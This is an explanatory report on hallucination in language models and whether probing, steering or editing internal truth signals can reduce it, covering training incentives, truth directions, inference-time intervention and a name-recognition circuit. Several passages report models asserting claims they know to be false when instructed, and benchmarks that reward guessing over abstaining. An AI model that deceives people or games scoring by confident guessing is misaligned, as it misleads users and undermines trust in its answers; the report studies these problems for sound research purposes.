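# Truth-checking circuits in language models and whether editing or monitoring them can reduce hallucination

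## What a truth-checking circuit is and what an intervention on it must show

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Much of what these models write is accurate, but some of it is false and reads just like the rest. Researchers call this hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, which begins "a plausible but false or misleading response". This report uses a slightly narrower definition, in which a hallucination is a fluent, confident output that is false or unsupported, where the model was meant to state facts. The last condition excludes fiction and role-play.

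Researchers have found patterns in the internal activity of language models that track whether a statement is true, whether the model has the relevant information, or whether an answer it has just given is correct. Any such pattern is a truth signal. A truth-checking circuit is a set of connected components inside the model that computes a truth signal and passes it on to later computation. If a truth signal already indicates when the model is wrong, engineers could read the signal and stop the answer, or edit the signal to get a better answer. Whether they can is an empirical question, and much of the difficulty is in defining success.

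### Hallucination and why training leaves it in place

Hallucinating differs from lying, which is asserting a claim despite having the information that it is false, for instance because an instruction asks for it. Anthropic measures the two behaviours separately in its model Claude Mythos 5.1. Compared with recent Claude models, it more often follows instructions to assert low-harm claims that it knows to be false. On factual questions without access to sources, it also declines less often than its predecessor, so it gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Only the incorrect answers are hallucinations. The difference matters for studying the model's internals. A truth signal should register "false" during a lie, while the text asserts the opposite, but the signal may be absent or wrong during a hallucination.

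Unfaithfulness to a document is also different from factual error. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, November 2026), a review of 116 works, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. If a model is asked who holds the office today, copying that name is faithful to the passage but factually wrong, while the correct name has no support in the passage. An edit that makes a model follow its sources more closely will therefore also make it repeat more of their mistakes.

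Leading models still hallucinate, though much less than they did. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. Its net score adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and counts refusals as zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads it in late 2026, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% wrong. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. The improvement is probably larger than this comparison suggests, since the newer version drops questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. This is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, and it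 mostly declines the rest. Its net score is still lower than Claude Fable 5.2's because it gets fewer questions right.

The main explanation from training incentives comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It has two halves, one for each stage of training. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate the distribution of a huge body of text. The argument compares this with an apparently easier task, which the paper names Is-It-Valid: given a mixture of valid statements and random errors, half and half, label each one. Any language model can do this task after a fashion, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a lower bound:

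$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements the model mislabels, and $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors. That ratio is small for a birthday, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly the model's probabilities match real frequencies, and the pretraining objective pushes it towards zero. So where nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones, the model has to generate errors, even if every sentence in the training text is true. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound implies that if 20% of them appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong.

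Later training could in principle teach the model to abstain in these cases, that is, to say "I don't know" instead of giving an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked give no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above $t$. With $t$ at 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses three points.

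*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, compares OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. Yet o4-mini still scores slightly higher on plain accuracy.

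OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. If training rewarded guessing, the model may well still contain a signal that an answer is a guess, which a detector could find. But if the model never learned the fact, an edit cannot retrieve it, and the best possible result is an abstention.

### How a model handles a false sentence

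Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney". (The capital is Canberra. Models rarely get capitals wrong in practice, since the training text repeats them so often, but the example is easy to follow.) The model splits the sentence into tokens and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + a + m$$

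The running vector $h$ is the residual stream, which Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, describes as the channel that accumulates the contributions of all the layers. Every component reads from it and writes to it, so a truth signal computed in one part of the model can affect later components only through the residual stream.

The term $a$ comes from the attention heads. Each head compares the current token with the earlier ones and brings over a mixture of their information, weighted by that comparison. At the token "Sydney", one head might bring over the information that the sentence is about Australia and another that it is about capitals. The term $m$ comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons that works on one token position at a time. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the residual stream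 and adds its own fixed vector when the pattern is present. Research that Naseem surveys suggests that MLP layers work like a lookup table for facts, so that the input "capital of Australia" produces an output pointing to "Canberra".

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of units, called SAE latents, with only a few active at once. A latent may have a readable meaning, such as "name of a city" or "claim in need of a source".

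To find out whether the model registers that the Sydney sentence is false, researchers have four main tools.

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. To build one for truth, researchers record the residual stream $h$ at the last token of many true and false sentences, then fit weights $w$ so that $w \cdot h$ is high for true sentences and low for false ones. If the two groups separate along $w$, it gives a truth direction in activation space. Steering means adding a chosen vector $v$ to the residual stream while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $v$ points towards "true", the model might begin to treat the Sydney sentence as true.

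Ablation removes a component or a direction, by setting it to zero or to its average value, so that researchers can observe what changes. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run into another. For example, one could run the model on the Canberra sentence, save the residual stream at the last token in some layer, and paste it into the run on the Sydney sentence. If the model now judges the Sydney sentence true, the pasted vector carried the information behind that judgment. Patching has an advantage over steering because the inserted value comes from a real run, so it lies within the range the component takes on ordinary inputs. A steering vector with a large $\alpha$ can push the model into states that ordinary inputs would never produce.

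### Three kinds of truth-checking

People use "truth-checking" for at least three different things a model might do, and findings about one do not necessarily apply to the others.

One is judging a complete statement. The model is given the Sydney sentence, perhaps by a user, and something in its activations distinguishes that sentence from the Canberra one. Most probe studies of truth test this. Inference-time intervention, which steers attention heads along a truth direction, builds on it.

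Subject recognition happens before there is an answer to check. When a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model first has to determine whether it recognises "Australia". An invented country should produce a different internal state, and researchers have found SAE latents that distinguish known from unknown names. But a model that has learned a great deal about Australia can still answer "Sydney", and a recognition signal would not detect that error.

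Verification is the last step. After the model has written "Sydney" as its own answer, some computation compares that answer with information the model has stored or can derive again. Huang similarly distinguishes a model's confidence that it can answer a question from its confidence in a particular answer.

The three signals also call for different repairs. A recognition signal can justify abstaining, but it doesn't contain the correct answer. A verification signal comes too late to change the first draft, but it can trigger a second one. A signal that separates true sentences from false ones when the model reads them may have no effect when the model writes.

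### The ladder of claims

An experiment on a truth signal can support claims of very different strength. It helps to set them out in order:

1. The signal predicts errors.
2. Editing the signal changes the model's behaviour.
3. The model itself relies on the signal in ordinary, unedited runs.
4. Editing the signal makes the model's outputs more accurate.
5. Nothing else of value is lost.

Even successful prediction can be misleading. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. They found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem. It gives the example of BERT, an older language model,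 with entirely random weights, so that the network has learned nothing. A simple probe on the activations for 300 film-review sentences still predicts with some success whether the review is positive. The paper also cites work that found circuits and interpretable-looking SAE latents in random networks.

A probe can detect the mood of a film review from a random network because the network still passes along some trace of the input words, and the probe learns to predict the mood from that trace. The same could easily happen with truth. If the false sentences in a collection about capitals keep naming Sydney and Toronto, famous cities that are not capitals, a probe can score well by learning those names. Researchers therefore need a random control, in which they fit the same probe to the same architecture with randomised weights and credit the trained model only with the difference in score.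 When the paper applies this control to probes, some discoveries disappear and the remaining effects shrink substantially.

Editing also needs a random control, because a large enough edit in any direction will disrupt a model, and that disruption alone may well change its verdict on the Sydney sentence. Huang therefore recommends comparing each edit with edits of the same size in random directions. Huang also recommends checking the signal itself, using matched statements with reversed labels and paraphrases that preserve the fact. Applying a vector in both directions helps too. If the vector makes the model reject the Sydney sentence and its reverse makes the model accept it, disruption is a poor explanation.

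Changing a model's behaviour by editing a signal doesn't show that the model relies on that signal. A fairly simple test of reliance is to remove the signal and see whether the model gets worse at telling true from false.

Networks often have several pathways that can do the same job, so when an experimenter ablates one, another can compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination. A model may therefore use a signal even if ablating it has no effect. A patching experiment can mislead in the other direction by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. Showing that a model relies on a signal requires several kinds of intervention that agree, preferably using activation values in the range the model normally produces.

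An edit could reduce false answers even if it acts on a direction that the model never uses on its own. That might satisfy an engineer, but it isn't enough to show that someone has found a truth-checking circuit. The engineer also has some reason to care whether the model relies on the direction, because if no one knows why an edit works, there is little reason to expect it to work on new kinds of question.

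The random controls are also a fairly weak test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well, and all of them may beat the random controls.

### Fewer false answers, or just fewer answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. An intervention brings the wrong answers down to 20. That could be a large improvement or none, as these invented cases show:

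| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as share of answers given | Wrong, as share of questions not answered correctly | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 100% | 20 |
| Declines half the questions at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40% | 29% | 10 |
| Declines mostly where it would have erred | 55 | 20 | 25 | 27% | 44% | 35 |
| Corrects half of its errors | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 100% | 60 |

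The model that declines at random gives half as many false answers, but it also gives 30 fewer correct ones, and its remaining answers are exactly as unreliable as before. Yet it has the lowest hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it (fifth column), while the model that corrects its errors shows no improvement on that measure. This is not a flaw in the benchmark, which also publishes accuracy and a net score, but a paper that reports only the hallucination rate can make random refusals look better than corrected errors.

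Huang puts the relation in a formula. Let coverage $C$ be the share of questions the model answers, and $R_{\text{sel}}$ the share of those answers that are wrong. The share of all questions that end in a false answer is then

$$R_{\text{joint}} = C \cdot R_{\text{sel}}$$

and one can lower it through either factor. In the random case above, coverage falls from 1 to 0.5 and $R_{\text{sel}}$ stays at 0.4.

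Real interventions tend to fall in between. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Judging by the published scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, and its correct answers from 49% to 42%. That tradeoff is good for most purposes, and the method needs no access to the model's internals. A method that reads or edits truth signals should do at least as well.

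Informativeness should also be measured, because a model can answer every question and still tell the user very little. For example, "Australia's capital is a city in the south-east" is true but doesn't name the city. Huang reports results for DoLa, a method that chooses words by comparing the predictions of earlier and later layers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1% in one model. The share that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, so the whole gain came from informativeness, which rose from 69.0% to 92.4%. Someone who read only the combined score would have wrongly concluded that the model had become more truthful.

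Averages can also hide damage to individual answers. Huang proposes measuring each edit's repair rate (the share of initially wrong answers that become right) and harm rate (the share of initially right answers that become wrong). In the example with 60 right and 40 wrong, an edit that repairs 20 answers and harms none leaves 80 right. An edit that repairs 30 and harms 10 also leaves 80 right, but it spoils one in six of the answers the model already had right.

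## Steering a model along a truth direction

If true and false sentences separate along some direction in a model's activations, an engineer can push the activations towards the true side as the model writes, to try to make its text more truthful. Researchers have tried this since 2023. It usually raises scores on the benchmark used to find the direction, but on other factual questions scores rise only slightly, stay the same or fall.

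### How to find the direction

The simplest method subtracts one average from another. Researchers run the model on many true and many false sentences, record the residual stream at the last token of each, and compute

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

where $\mu^{+}$ is the mean activation over the true sentences and $\mu^{-}$ the mean over the false ones. A new sentence with activation $x$ gets the score $\theta \cdot x$, which should be high if the sentence is true. The usual alternative is the weight vector $w$ of a linear probe, which logistic regression fits so that

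$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

matches the labels as closely as possible.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the two methods in Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using simple sentences that were clearly true or false, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They used activation patching to find where the model represents whether a sentence is true. They gave the model the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, asked it to label the claim true or false, and replaced some of its activations with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. Some of the activations that most affected the label were over the sentence's last word and full stop.

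Directions from that position transferred surprisingly well. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were just detecting plausible text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. A probe for probable text did worse than chance on sentences like this, so the models must represent something about truth other than plausibility.

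They then gave the model prompts that contained a false statement and asked for a label, TRUE or FALSE, and added $\theta$ to the activations at the end of the statement. They scored each edit on a scale where 0 means that the label did not move and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it does real truths. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean-difference direction computed from city sentences and their negations scored 0.85. Reversing the edit, to make true statements look false, scored 0.97. The logistic-regression direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52 on the same two tests, though both kinds of probe classify about equally well. This is probably because logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid other features that interfere with classification, which helps it classify but means the vector no longer points along the truth feature.

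There are two reasons for caution. First, the mean-difference direction for *probable* text also scored 0.70 and 0.54, so plausibility may account for some of the effect. In the Spanish sentences used in this test, true statements are nearly always the probable ones. Second, the edit changed how the model labelled a sentence it was reading, which may not affect what it writes.

### Negation and the limits of one direction

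A direction fitted on plain statements often fails when a sentence contains "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a second dimension. The recipe needs four groups of sentences: affirmative and negated, each both true and false. Subtracting means gives one truth direction for affirmative sentences, $t_A$, and another for negated ones, $t_N$. From these,

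$$t_G \propto t_A + t_N, \qquad t_P \propto t_A - t_N$$

The general direction $t_G$ separates true sentences from false ones regardless of their grammar. The polarity direction $t_P$ separates them one way in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns a mixture of the two directions.

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted an axis on affirmative facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The axis reached an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually scored false negated statements above true ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts. One plausible explanation, which Marks and Tegmark suggested, is that the affirmative axis partly tracks how closely two things are associated. "The capital of Australia is not Canberra" is false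 even though "Canberra" and "Australia" are closely associated.

The classifier in *Truth is Universal*, which separates the two dimensions, told simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Bürger and colleagues found the same structure in models from different families and took it to be a general fact about language models. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the structure varies by layer. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for plain city sentences was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but until about layer 10 it ranked false negated sentences above true ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed, the general and polarity directions each explained about a third of the truth-related variation. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. The two-dimensional structure therefore seems to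 describe one stage of the model's computation.

Poulis and colleagues found a more serious limit with claims that need some working out. They tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on these, little better than guessing, while a probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82. So the model carries some information about whether the count is right, but along a different direction. Results were similar for equations with more than one operation. Even for simple facts, putting "Is the following correct?" before the sentence turned the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one in the early and middle layers. The models tested had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may well be more consistent. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements using "larger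 than" and "smaller than" separated along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but along a shared direction in the 70-billion-parameter version.

### Why training might produce a truth direction

Pretraining doesn't label statements as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a model would have a truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that having one helps the model predict text. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. For example, the claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to come next in a text that has already described the moon landing as a hoax.

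They checked this in a corpus of news articles whose annotators had marked each mention of an event as certainly true, certainly false or uncertain. About 2.1% of the mentions with a certain label were false. If these were scattered at random, both mentions in a pair from the same article would be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%, about double. The effect is modest and comes from a kind of text that contains few falsehoods, but it is in the expected direction.

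They then built a toy dataset in which each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "Australia's capital, Canberra, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that checks the first attribute can therefore predict whether the second will match what it has memorized. With many possible attributes, the check lowers the prediction loss by the binary entropy of $\rho$, which peaks at one bit when $\rho$ is one half.

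A transformer with a single layer learns to do this check by subtraction. After it has read subject $x$ and attribute $y$, its residual stream contains, among other things,

$$\beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

where $g(x)$ is the attribute that the model has memorised for $x$, $u$ is the output vector for a given attribute, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive weights. If the sentence gives the memorised attribute, the two terms largely cancel. If it gives a different one, both remain and the vector is longer. The next step in the network, normalisation, divides the vector by its length. After a false statement this shrinks everything else in the vector, including the prediction of the next attribute, so the model becomes less confident. The same rescaling places true and false contexts on opposite sides of a plane, which is what a linear probe needs. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that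 without the normalisation this model has no such plane. During training, the memorised facts come first and the truth direction develops later.

The toy model shows one way a truth direction could arise, but large models may do something else. If they do work this way, the direction marks a statement as true when it matches the most common answer in the training data. A popular misconception would then register as true, and the model would have nothing to compare a statement against if it had never memorised the relevant fact. Such a direction could help only when the model has stored the right answer and is about to write something else.

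### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-7B on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. A classifier on the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model could produce true answers. They designed a five-step method, ITI, to close this gap.

1. Join each question to each of its listed true and false answers, which gives 5,918 pairs, and run them all through the model.
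2. Record the output of every attention head at the last token, and fit a separate probe for each head. Many of these probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%.
3. Keep the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues settled on 48.
4. For each of these heads, compute the direction $\theta$ from the mean output on false answers to the mean output on true ones, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the outputs along it.
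5. While the model writes, add a shift to each chosen head at every token:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h\left(\text{Att}_l^h + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\right)$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, $\text{Att}_l^h$ is the output of head $h$, and $Q_l^h$ maps that output back into the residual stream. The shift is the same for every question, so it adds almost no computation. Li and colleagues chose $\alpha = 15$, which moves each head's output by 15 standard deviations, almost certainly outside its natural range.

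TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a true answer, so its main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative. ITI raised this score from 30.5% to 43.5% in LLaMA-7B, and from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions. The choice of direction mattered, since under a slightly different protocol a random direction scored 31.2% and the mean difference scored 42.3%.

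These were large gains for 2023, but showing LLaMA-7B a few example answers in the prompt raised the same score to 49.5%, more than ITI did, without requiring access to the model's internals. Combining the two methods raised it to 51.4%. Some of the gain in truthfulness also came from less informative answers. Vicuna, another descendant of LLaMA, went from 55.6% to 88.6% true answers, but judging by the published scores, its informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. As Li and colleagues increased the steering strength, the model answered "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score eventually dropped.

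The TruthfulQA directions also brought small improvements on other datasets. For example, accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 46.6% to 51.3%. But in that test the model only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4, which is closer to judging a statement than to producing an answer.

Later tests with free-form answers were less encouraging. *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used ITI as a baseline for a different method, again with directions from TruthfulQA. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 graded as correct.

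| | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 35.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with ITI | 37.5 | 35.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 26.5 | 34.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2-7B with ITI | 17.0 | 32.2 | 3.0 |

Steering improves the Llama model only on TruthfulQA. It makes the Qwen model worse on all three benchmarks, including the one that supplied the directions, perhaps because a steering strength that suited the original LLaMA was wrong for Qwen. Sampling 20 answers from the unedited Llama model and keeping the most consistent one scored 39.0, 35.0 and 6.0. This did about as well as steering or better on every benchmark, without using the model's internal activations.

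The geometry may explain the HaluEval result. According to *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval across eight models, worse than guessing. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and the two directions were almost perpendicular. Steering along the TruthfulQA direction would then barely move a model along the direction that tracks correctness on HaluEval. Training one probe on several datasets considerably improved transfer in instruction-tuned models. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found nearly perpendicular directions for most pairs of tasks, but the directions for factual recall tests, such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA, partly overlapped. It therefore seems fairer to test steering on factual recall with a direction that was also fitted on factual recall.

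### No corrections in seven models

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, ran that test on seven models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Qwen2.5-7B, asking each one 500 TriviaQA questions. For each model, they found the layer where a probe best distinguished right answers from wrong ones and computed the difference of means there. They then added this vector to the residual stream just before the first word of the answer, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

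The probes were also mediocre detectors. Roy and colleagues compared them with the model's output confidence, which is the probability it gave to the words of its own answer, adjusted for length. Confidence had the higher AUROC in all five models with 410 million parameters or more. It scored 0.761 against the probe's 0.660 in Pythia-6.9B, and 0.752 against 0.671 in Qwen2.5-7B. The probe's one advantage is that it can be used before the model has written anything, but its AUROC at that point was only 0.63 in Qwen2.5-7B.

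The zero result may not hold for stronger edits or more capable models. The edit changed a single layer at a single token, whereas ITI shifts 48 heads at every token. Roy and colleagues also tried the final layer, which made no difference, but they left edits at several positions or layers for later work. Six of the seven models were base models with no training to follow instructions, and most were very small by present standards. Pythia-160M answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. It had presumably never learned most of the answers, so the best it could do was abstain, which would have counted as a failure in this experiment.

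Exactly zero corrections is also a little suspicious. Qwen2.5-7B got about 180 questions wrong, and almost any disturbance that changes 180 wrong answers should make a few of them right by luck. Roy and colleagues report zero corrections even when the model's output was sampled with some randomness, where simply asking again would normally fix a few. They don't report how often steering changed an answer or compare their vector with a random one, so the edit may have pushed in a useless direction or barely affected the output. Either way, the experiment doesn't support the idea that a vector good for detection is automatically good for control, but it is weaker evidence against steering in general than "0% in seven models" suggests.

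*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) also reports a negative result, but it used large pushes. It steered models fine-tuned on wrong answers, and even the smallest push was as long as the model's average activation vector. The effects were small and inconsistent, and some of the generated text was incoherent, which made the scoring unreliable. The paper concludes that its results are not reliable evidence for or against the direction having a causal role.

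Steering has worked better against lying than against hallucination. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering along an honesty direction cut the rate of dishonesty by 60% on MASK, a benchmark where instructions push the model to deceive. A model that lies on instruction has the right answer available, but a hallucinating model often doesn't.

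### Whether linear probes find truth at all

All these methods assume that the direction represents truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, dispute three assumptions behind this view. The usual probes treat true and false as opposite ends of one line, take human labels as a guide to what the model has learned, and read only the last token, though the signal may be elsewhere.

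Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on true statements, false statements, and statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". No model can have learned anything about Staakess, so a probe should label the statement neither true nor false. Across 16 models, probes with only two classes often confidently labelled such statements true or false, even after a statistical adjustment that let them decline to choose. This matters for hallucination because models are likely to make things up about unfamiliar subjects. A new probe with three classes did much better, and its directions for "true" and "false" were far from opposite. If that is right, pushing a model away from "false" isn't the same as pushing it towards "true", and neither is the same as pushing it towards "I don't know".

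They also tested whether the directions affect what a model writes. They stopped the model after "The city of Riga is in", shifted its activations, and measured how much more this changed the probability of "Latvia" than that of a random alternative. This test is closer to question answering than Marks and Tegmark's labelling test. The mean-difference direction had the weakest effect of the four they tried, at 0.155 standard deviations, compared with 0.439 for the "true" direction of the three-class probe. The method of Bürger and colleagues reached 0.411 even though its probe classified less accurately and transferred poorly, so a direction's accuracy at detecting falsehood seems to be a poor predictor of how well it steers.

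Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, objects on logical grounds that no probe, linear or nonlinear, can be right about every English sentence. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own complete definition of truth. Consider the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE". If the sentence is true, the probe scores it as false, and if it is false, the probe scores it as true, so the probe is wrong either way. Allowing scores between 0 and 1 handles the simplest paradoxes, since a sentence that denies its own truth can score 0.5, but "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" brings the problem back. Jansma also built a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, which classified 94% of 36 ordinary sentences correctly but gave erratic scores to the paradoxical ones.

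The argument is sound but has little bearing on hallucination. It proves that every probe fails on some sentences, but the sentences it constructs are about the probe, while users ask about capitals, drug doses and court cases. Similarly, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet engineers routinely establish that particular programs do. A useful intervention needs a probe that is reliable on ordinary claims, and Jansma grants that probes work surprisingly well in simple cases. The failures on counting, new datasets and invented cities are a much bigger worry, because they involve the sort of thing people ask.

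### Steering only when a probe fires

ITI applies the same push to every answer, including those already right. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that several studies have found a fixed steering strength too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. An obvious remedy is to use the probe to determine when to steer.

Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, do this with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. After each new token, probes on 24 attention heads estimate the probability $p$ that the answer is going wrong. If $p$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$ of 0.4 to 0.5, the system deletes the last ten tokens and writes them again while steering the same heads, with strength

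$$r = p \cdot \alpha$$

and it continues to steer from there on. Below the threshold it does nothing. Going back matters because a detector usually fires after the error, when steering can only affect the words that follow.

| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA | True (%) | Informative (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 66.8 | 99.5 | 66.5 |
| ITI | 94.5 | 80.6 | 76.1 |
| Adaptive steering with backtracking | 93.9 | 85.8 | 80.6 |

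The adaptive method does not give more true answers than ITI. Its advantage comes entirely from giving more informative answers, which is consistent with it leaving more good answers unchanged. It is still much less informative than the unedited model, which was informative almost every time. Without backtracking, the combined score drops to 62.1%, below that of the unedited model. Scaling the strength with $p$ mattered less. A fixed strength with the same trigger did slightly better on open-ended answers (82.1%) but worse on multiple choice.

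The method also raised average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests from 65.1% to 78.8%, but the gains varied widely. The largest, from 60.2% to 93.5%, was on choosing a sensible ending for a short story. On MMLU, a broad exam that comes closest of the six to testing factual knowledge, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 62.4%.

Other recent work also replaces the fixed push. *TRACESTEER* (2026) steers diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it word by word. It finds that steering at a fixed strength can make these models less factual, even if the direction changes as the text develops. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty at each step to guide the edit, rather than a fixed truth direction.

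A trigger's reliability depends on its probe's accuracy. On a dataset like HaluEval, where a TruthfulQA probe ranks answers worse than chance, the same system would tend to interrupt correct answers and let wrong ones pass.

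## The circuit that decides whether a model recognises a name

When a model never learned the answer to a question, the signal most likely to help is whether it recognises the person, film or place it is asked about, because failing to recognise it should make the model abstain. Researchers at Anthropic traced a circuit that seems to work this way in one of their commercial models, and another group found a matching pair of SAE latents in a small open model. Editing these signals can make a model abstain or fabricate an answer. But an audit from October 2026 found little sign that the open model relies on the two latents when nobody is editing them.

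### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The method breaks the model's activity into interpretable units called features, which are much like SAE latents, and maps how they strengthen or weaken one another on a given prompt. The model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features switches on for almost any question in a chat, and the model answers only if something suppresses them.

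Suppose a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model has no information about anyone of that name. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features, and the name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further. Features related to sport still push the model towards naming a sport. But nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, so they outweigh the sport features and the reply begins with an apology.

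If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, the same default starts, but the name also activates features specific to Jordan. These turn on "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit both the "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups. With the default suppressed, the model answers "Basketball".

Anthropic's researchers tested this account by editing the features. When they switched on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model quite consistently replied that he plays chess. When they inhibited those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave a word that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

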